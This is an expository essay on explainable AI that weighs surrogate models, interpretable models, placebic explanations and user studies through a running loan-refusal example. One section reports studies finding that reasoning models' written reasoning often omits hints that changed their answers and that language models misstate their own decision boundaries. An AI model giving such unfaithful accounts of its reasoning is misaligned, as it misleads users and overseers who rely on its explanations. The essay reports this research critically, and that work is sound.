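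A surrogate involves a trade-off between simplicity, accuracy and the range of cases it covers. Suppose a program makes copies of Ana's application, each with one small change: one missed payment fewer, one loan fewer, another 10,000 of income or another year at her address. They score 9, 5, 7 and 4, and the lender would refuse all of them. A surrogate fitted to these decisions would give every feature a weight of zero. It would agree with the lender in every case it covers, but it would imply that nothing about Ana's application mattered. If the program allowed larger changes, the surrogate would show that missed payments and income made a difference. Ana would have no way of knowing which range someone had chosen.

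Even within a suitable range, one weight per feature may not be enough, because no single number captures how a feature such as wings affects your belief about what an animal is. Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt Miller's arthropods to show this. If you think an animal is a bee because it has six legs and four wings, hearing that it has three wings won't change your mind, since it could have lost one. Hearing that it has two might persuade you that it is a fly. To accept that it is a spider, you would want eight legs and no wings.

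Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that surrogates suit experts who know where the surrogates are inaccurate, and doubt that they help people like Ana. They prefer counterfactual explanations, such as "With an income of 60,000, we would have approved you," which a program can compute exactly from the original model. The same three people had proposed these explanations two years earlier, so their preference is unsurprising, but exactness is a real advantage.

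### Should models need a separate explanation?

Rudin would avoid the problem. She objects to *black boxes*, models that are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow, and to building a second model to explain the first. She argues that "explanations must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model. Nobody would then need the original, which would have been understandable in the first place.

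This argument applies to surrogates that are supposed to stand in for a whole model, but not to every explanation of one prediction. The statement about an income of 60,000 is exactly true of the lender's rule, even though it is nothing like a copy of the rule. Rudin objects to such statements for a different reason, that the smallest useful change varies from person to person and often depends on facts outside the database.

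Rudin has stronger reasons for distrusting explanations of black boxes. Some leave out so much that they make no sense. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, but for one photograph they looked almost identical whether they were supposed to explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "flute". An engineer who suspects a fault also has to examine two models instead of one. At the least, Rudin would call approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

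Her alternative is an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. The lender's rule is an example. She argues that interpretable models usually need not be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions by more than that. In her best-known comparison, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

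Some defenders of black-box models accept that explanations of these models are partly false but deny that this is a defect. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, compares these explanations to idealizations, the deliberate falsehoods in scientific models. For example, physicists learn about real gases from the ideal gas law, which treats particles as if they never interacted. Fleisher argues that if idealized models can give people a genuine understanding of gases, a surrogate model can give them some understanding of a neural network without perfect fidelity or a similar algorithm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds the condition that people should know where and how an explanation departs from the truth.

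Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation benefits doctors if it lets them predict how a system's output would change with its input, even if the explanation doesn't reproduce the system's workings. They also observe that people rely on human experts even though the experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. The point about prediction has a limit, because the postcode surrogate predicts the lender's decisions about existing applicants perfectly but fails as soon as Ana acts on it.

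Sullivan accepts that falsehood can be useful but asks when it is. On the theory of idealization she applies, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law can ignore collisions between gas particles because, at low pressure and high temperature, they barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the institute treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only five kilometres, while letting nitrogen from farms travel much further. This made a great difference to the result, because the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The institute later removed the assumption.

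The postcode surrogate fails by this standard because it replaces everything that makes a difference to Ana's score with something that makes none. Sullivan judged that leading feature-attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail too, although she thinks people could improve them. Her standard seems the right one because it depends on what was distorted rather than how much. But applying it requires knowing which parts of a model make a difference, and people usually want an explanation in order to find that out.

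Another reply, made in *No silver bullet*, is that interpretable models need explaining too. The paper also notes that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. Ana, for example, could read the lender's whole rule and still want somebody to tell her which of her four features to mention in a complaint. Miller's criteria would apply to that answer, but she could at least check it against the rule.

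Rudin's position is hard to fault when a model uses a few dozen meaningful features to decide something important. A lender that can use four features and a threshold has little excuse for using a black box and approximating it afterwards. Her claim is weaker for images and language. Fleisher notes that many developers see a large gain in accuracy from neural networks in recognizing images and translating text, and no list of rules can hold a conversation. Rudin herself accepts that explaining a black box can help expose a flaw. One team's network for reading X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable" printed on some of the images, and she thinks an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this.

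### Explanations that are believed without being true

*Plausibility* is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it has fidelity. An explanation can be plausible even when the model has learned nothing. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which some methods gave reassuring explanations for untrained models.

The best-known evidence about empty explanations comes from an experiment by Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who asked people about to use a library photocopier to let someone else go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told "because I'm in a rush", and 93% if told "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

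Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with an app that recommended meals. Their 30 participants planned a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got placebic ones, which had the form of a reason without the content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read about calories, nutritional values and how certain the app was.

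| | No explanation | Placebic | "Real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Because the groups were so small, Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. All the participants had a background in information technology, and lunch is a low-stakes decision. The placebic version also told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise more than to an empty "because".

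The study is also relevant to the question of truth because the app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it. The "real" explanations were more informative than the placebic ones, but they described a calculation that never took place. Even so, 18 of the 20 people who got either kind of explanation agreed that the algorithm provided truthful information, compared with three of the 10 who got none.

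People don't accept every explanation they are given. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest and gave them "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but low in fidelity. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions, and fewer of those who got bogus explanations followed the AI. The two studies may differ because most people have opinions about pop songs, but few know how an algorithm should plan a diet. Ana is probably closer to the dieters. She knows her own finances, but she has no intuition about how many points she should lose for a missed payment.

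People can also make the opposite error and trust a model too little. In an experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A developer whose accurate model uses strange features would lose users' confidence by explaining it truthfully.

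### When the truth contradicts what people believe

Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence helps explain such results. Its seven principles describe how explanations relate to what people already believe, and they imply that people more readily accept an explanation that fits those beliefs. Giving reasons can also strengthen a belief. Jesse Preston and Nicholas Epley gave people an unfamiliar claim from psychology and asked some of them to list things it could explain, and others to list things that could explain it. Both groups then thought the claim more probable than people who had done neither.

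Molnar includes consistency with prior beliefs in his list, but recognizes that a true explanation can conflict with those beliefs. For example, buyers expect a bigger house to cost more. If a model has learned from some complicated interaction in the data to predict a lower price for a few houses because they are bigger, a true explanation of those predictions will strike people as wrong. Molnar suggests making the model monotonic in size, so that extra size can never lower a predicted price.

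With that solution, the developer changes the model until a believable explanation of it is true. Leaving the model alone and telling buyers what they would rather hear also produces an explanation that agrees with their beliefs, but that explanation may be false. Molnar thinks fitting models to people's beliefs would probably make the models' predictions much worse. Rudin, who counts monotonicity among the ordinary ways of making a model interpretable, would expect a smaller loss of accuracy. A developer can measure that loss before deciding whether to change the model.

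Sometimes a good explanation should change what a person believes. A lender might mark people down for never having borrowed, because it has no record of how they repay. An applicant who has carefully avoided debt will find this hard to accept. The lender could falsely say that her income was too low, and she would believe it, but she would learn nothing that could help her. A better explanation would give the real reason and say why it matters to the lender.

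### Can language models explain their own answers?

A chatbot can give reasons for its answers, and they usually read well. But it generates them like all its other text, by producing what is likely to come next, which doesn't ensure that they describe the computation behind the answer. Researchers can test the reasons the same way as the postcode surrogate, by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output.

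In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, picked out the cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, and read the reasoning the model had written before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the written reasoning left out a hint that had evidently changed the answer.

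Counterfactuals are a harder test because they can be checked exactly. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues asked language models to alter an input so that they would have answered differently, and then gave them the altered input. The answers usually did change, but the alterations were far larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest alteration that would work, the models typically made changes too small to have any effect. If a model like these explained the lender's decisions, it might tell Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 200,000, which is true and useless. Asked for the smallest sufficient income, it might reply 45,000, which would be useful if it were true. (She would score 5.)

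Both studies used models that have since been replaced, so the rates may be different now, but the tests would work equally well on newer models. Hatherley and colleagues observe that human experts also misreport their reasons, which is a reason to check the experts too but does not excuse false explanations from models.

### Is leaving something out a kind of falsehood?

Molnar says that selecting only some causes omits part of the truth, since nobody could list the millions of causes behind a stock market crash. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, that makes an explanation incomplete but not unsound. But the word "because" can suggest something false. Someone who hears that an applicant was refused because she missed two payments may reasonably suppose that two missed payments would be enough for an ordinary applicant to be refused.

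Sullivan's test for idealizations suggests checking this by keeping the features that the explanation names, setting all the others to their values in the reference case, and seeing whether the outcome stays the same. Ana's missed payments alone fail this test, because an otherwise average applicant with two missed payments would get the loan, but her missed payments and her loans together pass it. An explanation that names both can therefore leave out her income and her years at her address without harming her understanding of why she did worse than the average applicant.

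It may still harm her plans, since a letter that names her loans may lead her to clear them and apply again, only to fall one point short. Whether a selection misleads depends on what the explainee will do with it as well as on the question she asked. The lender can easily prevent most of the damage by telling her that there were other reasons and that clearing her loans wouldn't be enough without another year at her address.

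A lender may also choose what to leave out in order to mislead. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer can discourage people from contesting a decision by attributing it to an acceptable feature, such as postcode, that stands in for a protected one. If a lender's model used postcodes that closely tracked applicants' ethnic groups, "because of your postcode" would be true of the model and would pass the test above, but it would leave out the link to ethnicity, which matters most to someone deciding whether to complain.

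## Do explanations that meet the criteria help people?

Whether a letter helps Ana depends on what counts as help. She might like it, feel that she understands the refusal, or be able to predict what the lender would decide about somebody else. Researchers have measured all of these outcomes and several others.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | People choose between explanations | Ana likes the shorter of two letters |
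| Felt understanding | People rate how well they understand | Ana says the refusal now makes sense |
| Ability to predict the model | People guess its output for new cases | Ana works out whether the lender would approve Ben |
| Quality of decisions | People decide with the model's help | A loan officer approves more people who repay |
| Learning | People decide without help afterwards | The officer still does so when the system is down |
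| Reliance that tracks accuracy | Researchers count the wrong outputs people accept and the correct ones they reject | The officer overrules the model mostly when it is wrong |

An explanation can succeed on one measure and fail on another. "You missed two payments" might satisfy Ana, but she would still guess wrong about what happened to Ben, who also missed two. A loan officer who copies a model that is right 90% of the time will usually make good decisions, but will learn nothing and accept all the model's mistakes.

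Rong and colleagues surveyed user studies and found that results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and performance, according to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). Much of the evidence is also self-reported. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, covered 90 studies, 60 of which measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. A questionnaire can show that people trust a system more, but not whether they trust it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

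Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had language models write text to accompany charts that explain a model's behaviour. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by a modest 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. These results don't show whether people got better at predicting the model's behaviour.

### Predicting what the model will do

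Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested prediction directly. Their 127 volunteers tried an imaginary app that calculated whether drinkers were over the legal driving limit. It used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the person had a full stomach.

In a training phase, the volunteers guessed the app's verdict on a series of drinkers and saw the correct answer after each guess. Some also got a counterfactual explanation, for instance that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5. Others got a causal explanation, that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and the rest read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then judged new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

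People who had seen counterfactuals predicted the app's verdicts more accurately than people who had seen bare descriptions, but no more accurately than people who had seen causal explanations. This is a little surprising, because a counterfactual also gives a value on the other side of the limit. People were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the causal explanations, and trusted them more. A lender that surveyed its customers to choose between the two formats would pick counterfactuals, and might wrongly conclude that customers learned more from them.

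The volunteers also understood explanations about categories, such as sex, more easily than explanations about quantities, such as weight. All four features in the lender's rule are quantities.

In another study that Warren and colleagues summarize, van der Waa and colleagues compared contrastive explanations that gave a rule with ones that gave examples, using a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. The rules were better at helping people identify the feature that had decided the advice, and they made people feel that they understood the system. But neither kind helped people predict the correct dose better than no explanation did, and people tended to follow the app even when it was wrong. Perhaps they knew which feature mattered but not how much it mattered. Ana could similarly learn that missed payments count against her without learning that each one subtracts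 six points.

Ulrike Kuhl and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of choosing a counterfactual. One picks the smallest change that gives the desired outcome, and the other also requires the altered case to look like real ones. Novices learning an unfamiliar game did better with the smallest changes, although both groups rated the experience similarly. Realism may matter more to people who already know the subject, because they would notice a case that could not exist.

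### Making better decisions and learning from them

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, studied whether people get better at a task by working with an AI system that gives explanations. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters such as Natalie, who is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities.

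The system recommended Pilates for Natalie. A *unilateral* explanation gave all the reasons in favour of Pilates, which suited her fitness, goals and preferences. A contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but Pilates was better for flexibility. To find the foil, the researchers fitted a model to choices that other people had made without help. It predicted the exercise people were most likely to choose other than the recommended one. This avoids the problem that people rarely state their foil, but the model predicts what an average person would think rather than what Natalie thinks.

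The 628 participants whose answers the researchers analysed did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of several kinds of help, then five more alone. (The first column of figures adjusts for how well people did at the start.)

| Help with the 14 middle tasks | Correct answers afterwards | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | not applicable |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
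| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

People who saw the predicted foil learned more than people who saw unilateral explanations. The effect size was 0.35, so the gap between the groups was about a third of the typical spread in scores. The effect size was 0.65 when they were compared with people who had no help. The predicted foil's advantage over a random one was smaller (0.26) and just short of statistical significance. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from the list was fairly sensible for most characters, so a random foil might do worse elsewhere.

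While people had help, contrastive explanations did not lead to better decisions than unilateral ones. People were right 56% of the time with the predicted foil, 58% with unilateral explanations and 31% when working alone. The system was right on about 71% of the tasks, so anyone who copied it every time would have beaten the average in each group, but would also have accepted every wrong recommendation. People can therefore make better decisions while relying on the system less appropriately.

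When the system was wrong, people who used it got 14% of answers right, compared with 29% for people without it. A contrastive explanation gives reasons to follow a recommendation even when the recommendation is bad. The study's design may also have hidden a benefit of contrast here, because the foil shown beside a wrong recommendation was an even worse choice.

How much people learned did not correlate with how competent they felt. People who committed to a choice before the system criticized it learned about as much as those who saw a predicted foil, but they felt less competent and less free to make their own decisions. If Buçinca and colleagues had asked only about feelings, they would have missed the main benefit of contrastive explanations over unilateral ones.

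The participants were crowd workers, and nobody retested them weeks later. Because they learned about exercise rather than about the system, the result is more relevant to training loan officers than to answering Ana, who wants to know how the lender reached its decision.

People can also learn the wrong things from explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study in which participants classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate during the task and afterwards, when they worked alone. As the paper notes, such studies measure people's accuracy rather than their understanding of the model, so the harm might have come from changes in trust.

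### Liking and trusting an explanation

Contrastive explanations are often shorter, which might be enough to make people prefer them. Winikoff (2026) measured both length and preference in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*. He studied belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, not classifiers that learn from data. BDI programs pursue goals by following plans, and they can cite the beliefs and goals in those plans as reasons.

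In one example, a robot goes to fetch coffee and starts by picking up its own staff card, which it needs for the kitchen. A full answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including the robot's goal of getting kitchen coffee, its preference for the kitchen over the shop, and the fact that Ann isn't in her office, where there is better coffee. The contrastive question "Why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?" has a two-part answer: the robot's own card was available, and it prefers to use that one. Across 1,000 randomly generated plans, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length once the full answer had more than ten parts.

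Winikoff then showed people six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the other two. One of the contrastive explanations seems to have failed because it used the wrong foil. The robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, so it didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. People who wondered why it had flipped the pancake at all would have needed that information.

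Even so, people given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more (median ratings of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5) than people given full ones (3.0 and 3.17). Ratings from people given no explanation (3.33 and 3.5) did not differ significantly from either group's. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust. The systems in his scenarios behaved correctly, so more trust was appropriate. Nobody tested whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a faulty robot, or whether they helped people predict what the robot would do next.

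*iLLuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024) turned theories of explanation into instructions for language models. A neural network used five weeks of students' online activity to predict whether they would pass a course. LIME or one of two counterfactual methods then identified the important features. A language model followed one of eight prompts to select some of these features, and wrote advice for the student. The prompts included one for abnormal causes, one for causes the student didn't already know, and others for contrast or necessary causes.

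How the prompt asked for contrast made a large difference to whether the model kept to the evidence. With a simple contrastive prompt and features from LIME, only 45% of the resulting reports were based solely on LIME's results. When the prompt first told the model to rephrase the question, which helps identify a foil, the figure was 98.5%. (GPT-4o, a language model, made most of these judgements, after agreeing with human experts about 95% of the time on a sample.)

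The researchers showed some of the new explanations to 114 university students, who preferred them to the ordinary output of the three methods 89.52% of the time. But each choice was between three new explanations and one ordinary one, so someone choosing at random would have picked a new one 75% of the time. The students still clearly liked the new explanations, and rated the contrastive ones 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the ordinary output.

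But ratings did not differ significantly between the theories. The improvement may have come from having a language model write readable advice, whichever theory it followed. Swamy and colleagues also report that, in a simulation, performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7% when students acted on the advice. They increased the features that matched the students' chosen actions and used a second network to predict the result. If successful students happen to study at regular hours, such a network will predict success for anyone who starts doing so, whether or not it would help them.

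### Should a system make a recommendation at all?

Miller later argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that explaining a recommendation is often the wrong way to help people make decisions. The paper describes two hypothetical friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, as most explainable AI does. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

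Miller objects that a recommendation tends to fix people's attention on one option. Some then accept it when it is wrong, while others reject it when it is right. An explanation does little to help because many people hardly look at it. He considers contrastive explanation part of the problem. An answer to "Why Pilates rather than resistance training?" gives reasons for Pilates and against resistance training, which he regards as persuasion. It gives no reasons against Pilates and no way to compare two options that the system did not recommend.

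Miller's alternative is *evaluative AI*, which offers evidence for and against whichever hypotheses a person wants to consider. For example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. A doctor who suspects one type of cancer could then see that the lesion's colour and bleeding support this diagnosis, while its itchiness and asymmetric shape count against it. Miller thinks this approach matches how experts reason. In a study he cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it.

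Miller says his earlier criteria still apply to evidence and trade-offs. He recommends evaluative AI for decisions that have serious consequences, are fairly infrequent, and leave a person accountable. This would suit a loan officer deciding whether to lend to Ana, but not Ana. She is not the one making the decision, and evidence for and against approving her would not tell her why the lender had refused.

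Miller also admits that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. The poll does little to address this worry because it measures only preference. Miller cites experiments on *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they see a recommendation, for instance by having them make their own decision first. The most effective versions reduced over-reliance slightly, but people liked them least.

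Le, Miller and colleagues (*Towards the New XAI*, 2024) ran the first controlled test of evaluative AI. They asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a recommendation and the evidence about it, calculated as weight of evidence. A second saw only the evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation.

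| Outcome | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for the hidden recommendation | Evidence about all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The error score is a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability a person gave that an answer was correct, and o is 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. Confident mistakes raise the score most. The third group's advantage was statistically significant but small. People in all three groups took about 18 minutes.

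The model was wrong about half of the 12 houses, which favours any method that makes people less inclined to agree with the model. The third group agreed with correct predictions or disagreed with wrong ones 61% of the time, compared with 54% for the first group. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, the first group would have done better, with 77% against 73%. The two groups would do equally well with a model that was right about 76% of the time. People might behave differently with a better model, but evaluative AI seems most useful where models are often wrong.

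In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices. Those who saw evidence about every price used it more often than the other groups, who tended to rely on what they already knew about houses. Those who saw evidence about every price also noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium, although the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, and it can mislead people even when they aren't given a recommendation.

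An independent test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), had less encouraging results. Participants read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income. They could earn up to £6 extra for accurate estimates. One group had no help, while the others got a recommendation, evidence for and against, both of these, or buttons that revealed the evidence. The version with buttons, which was meant to represent evaluative AI, did not significantly improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence.

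Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Le and colleagues showed the evidence by default, while Kornowicz left people to ask for it. Kornowicz's participants also judged only four cases, so they had less time to learn how to use the evidence. The number of options may also matter. With only two, evidence for a high income is also evidence against a low one, so looking at both hypotheses adds little to a single list of reasons. The same would be true of a loan decision if the only options were approval and refusal.

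Both studies used members of the public, whereas Miller had expert decision makers in mind. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that gives evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin lesions, but Kornowicz notes that nobody had yet tested it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) applies the approach in a clinical case study and cautions that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

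### Which criteria have researchers tested separately?

Contrast is the most studied criterion, but studies usually changed another property of the explanation at the same time. Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations covered only the points on which two exercises differed, so they were also more selective than the unilateral ones. Winikoff's contrastive explanations were shorter for the same reason. Warren and colleagues came closest to testing contrast alone, because their causal and counterfactual explanations each named one feature. In that comparison, contrast increased people's satisfaction and trust but not their ability to predict the app's output.

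A cleaner test would vary contrast and selection independently. For Ana, it would need four letters:

| | All four features | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | "Income added 16 points and years at your address added 5. Missed payments cost you 12 and loans cost you 6." | "Missed payments cost you 12 points and loans cost you 6." |
| Contrast with the average applicant | "You lost 6 points for missed payments, 4 for income, 4 for loans and 1 for years at your address." | "You lost 6 points for missed payments and 4 for loans." |

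Researchers could then ask each group of readers to predict the lender's decisions about other applicants. If only the letters in the right-hand column improved those predictions, the benefit would come from selection.

Some studies have tested selection specifically. Lai and colleagues greyed out words that people considered irrelevant, and Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of a music recommender they explained, with different results. One study that Warren and colleagues cite suggests that people prefer counterfactuals that change three or four features, slightly more than Molnar's limit of one to three reasons.

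Researchers have tested only some parts of the social criterion. One part is anticipating what the person receiving the explanation thinks. Comparing a predicted foil (the alternative outcome that an explanation contrasts with the actual one) with a random foil tests the effect of this. The result was promising but uncertain. Studies of chat interfaces test another part, conversation.

A few studies have directly tested the effect of truth, including the comparison of sound and unsound explanations of the music recommender. Experiments with placebic and bogus explanations show how people react to reasons that contain little or no truth. However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reviewed both experiments and correlational studies and concluded that neither had established whether understanding improves as explanations become more correct. Most earlier work had measured trust instead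 of understanding.

Abnormality has the weakest support as advice for designers. Psychologists have shown in detail when people cite unusual causes, but none of these user studies tested whether hearing about an unusual cause helps people. Swamy and colleagues' prompt for abnormal causes also asked for recent causes and ones the student could control, so even if students had clearly preferred the resulting explanations, the study would not have shown which kind of cause they liked.

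Developers of explanation methods rarely test them with users. A review cited by Warren and colleagues covered 117 papers on counterfactual explanation and found that only 21% included any user testing. About 7% tested the specific properties their methods were supposed to provide.

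## Where are the criteria the wrong standard?

In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar recommends his list for lay people and people with little time. But someone who is debugging a model, or is legally required to name every factor, needs what he calls a complete causal attribution. He doesn't work through an example of either case, but the lender's rule can serve as one for debugging.

### A fault that a good explanation hides

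Suppose that Ana and Ben use the same bank and have never missed a payment. The bank changes its date format, the lender's software misreads the new dates, and every customer of that bank ends up with two false missed payments on record. With correct records, Ana would have scored 15 and got the loan.

Ana asks why the lender approved Ben and refused her. The program answers that she has three loans and he has none, and that he has lived at his address for three years longer. This is contrastive, short and true of the rule, and it cites both of the differences between them. It contains no trace of the fault, because the same false entry appears in both records and the comparison cancels it. A complete account would look like this:

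| Feature | Ana's recorded value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 40,000 | +16 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −12 |
| Existing loans | 3 | −6 |
| Years at address | 5 | +5 |
| Total | | 3 |

Ana would object to the second line at once, but an engineer who doesn't know her would see two missed payments as ordinary. The engineer would need complete explanations for many applicants, and might then notice that nobody at this bank has fewer than two missed payments.

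The average applicant would have been a better foil here. Missed payments are the largest item in that comparison, so even a letter giving only one reason would have alerted Ana. But if the software had misread every bank's dates, the average would have shifted too, and this comparison would also have cancelled out the error. Someone looking for a fault doesn't know in advance which comparison will expose it, so she needs the information to make all of them.

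Even a complete account of a model may not be enough. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) discusses an algorithm that American hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care and treated cost as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of unequal access to treatment. An explanation of one patient's score would correctly have listed past costs as important, but Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that this would not have exposed the bias.

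Comparing patients with the same risk score did show the problem, because the Black patients were considerably sicker. So an auditor may need contrast as much as Ana does, but the auditor has to choose the groups to compare and bring in a measure that the score leaves out, in this case illness.

Explanations of single decisions can also miss a pattern across many people. In an invented example by Smart and Kasirzadeh, a hiring model takes 0.1 off a candidate's score for each year of a career gap. Among the women, 40% have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. Women therefore lose an average of 0.10 and men 0.01. A woman who is told only that the successful man had more leadership experience may get a true explanation of her own case without learning about this disparity.

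### From what people do to what software should do

Miller's survey describes how people explain things to one another, and some user studies suggest that people like the same properties in explanations from software. Concluding that software should provide these properties assumes that the explanations people prefer also help them. That can't be taken for granted, since volunteers in a study by Warren and colleagues liked counterfactual explanations more than causal ones but predicted no better with them.

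Molnar's entry on prior beliefs shows the gap most clearly. He cites confirmation bias, people's tendency to ignore information that contradicts what they already think, and concludes that good explanations agree with the explainee's beliefs. But the same evidence could equally be a reason to give people more support for a true explanation that they are inclined to reject. In his next entry, Molnar mentions another common error, misjudging how probable two things are together, but he doesn't suggest that explanations should copy it. He must be using some unstated standard besides human habit to decide which habits to copy.

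Defenders of the criteria can reply that an explanation doesn't explain anything if nobody can use it. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) imagine a credit officer who receives Shapley values for the 20 most important features. The officer doesn't know what the values mean and thinks low income is the only reason to reject an applicant. Overwhelmed, the officer stops trusting the model and ignores predictions that would have improved the bank's lending.

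This reply establishes that people's limits should constrain the form of an explanation, such as its length and vocabulary, but not that its content should follow their other preferences, such as their liking for familiar reasons. Martens and colleagues define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, roughly her working picture of how something operates. This definition leaves the same question open, since an explanation can fit Ana's mental model because she can understand it or because it repeats her mistakes.

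The objection shows only that a habit needs some justification besides being a habit, not that any particular criterion is wrong. Contrast is justified because an answer about the wrong foil doesn't answer the question. Brevity is justified when the reader is short of time. Agreement with prior beliefs is hard to justify unless the aim is only to have people accept what they hear.

### Explaining an event and understanding a model

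Like Miller, Molnar considers only everyday explanations, and he sets aside scientific questions such as why aliens haven't contacted us. That seems too narrow, since people who build or study models often ask general questions about them. Smart and Kasirzadeh describe methods for answering these. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows how a predicted house price changes with size, averaged over the other features. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability go further and try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

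Good explanations of single decisions don't provide this kind of understanding, even when taken together. Suppose that all the lender's applicants earned 50,000. A letter based on comparing applicants would never mention income, because income wouldn't distinguish one applicant from another. If a recession cut every income by 20,000, every score would fall by 8 points, and the average score would drop from 18 to 10, the lowest that gets a loan. A manager could work this out from the rule, but not from the letters, even after reading all of them. Focusing on abnormal causes makes the problem worse, because the letters would mention mainly rare features, while the model's general behaviour depended mostly on common ones.

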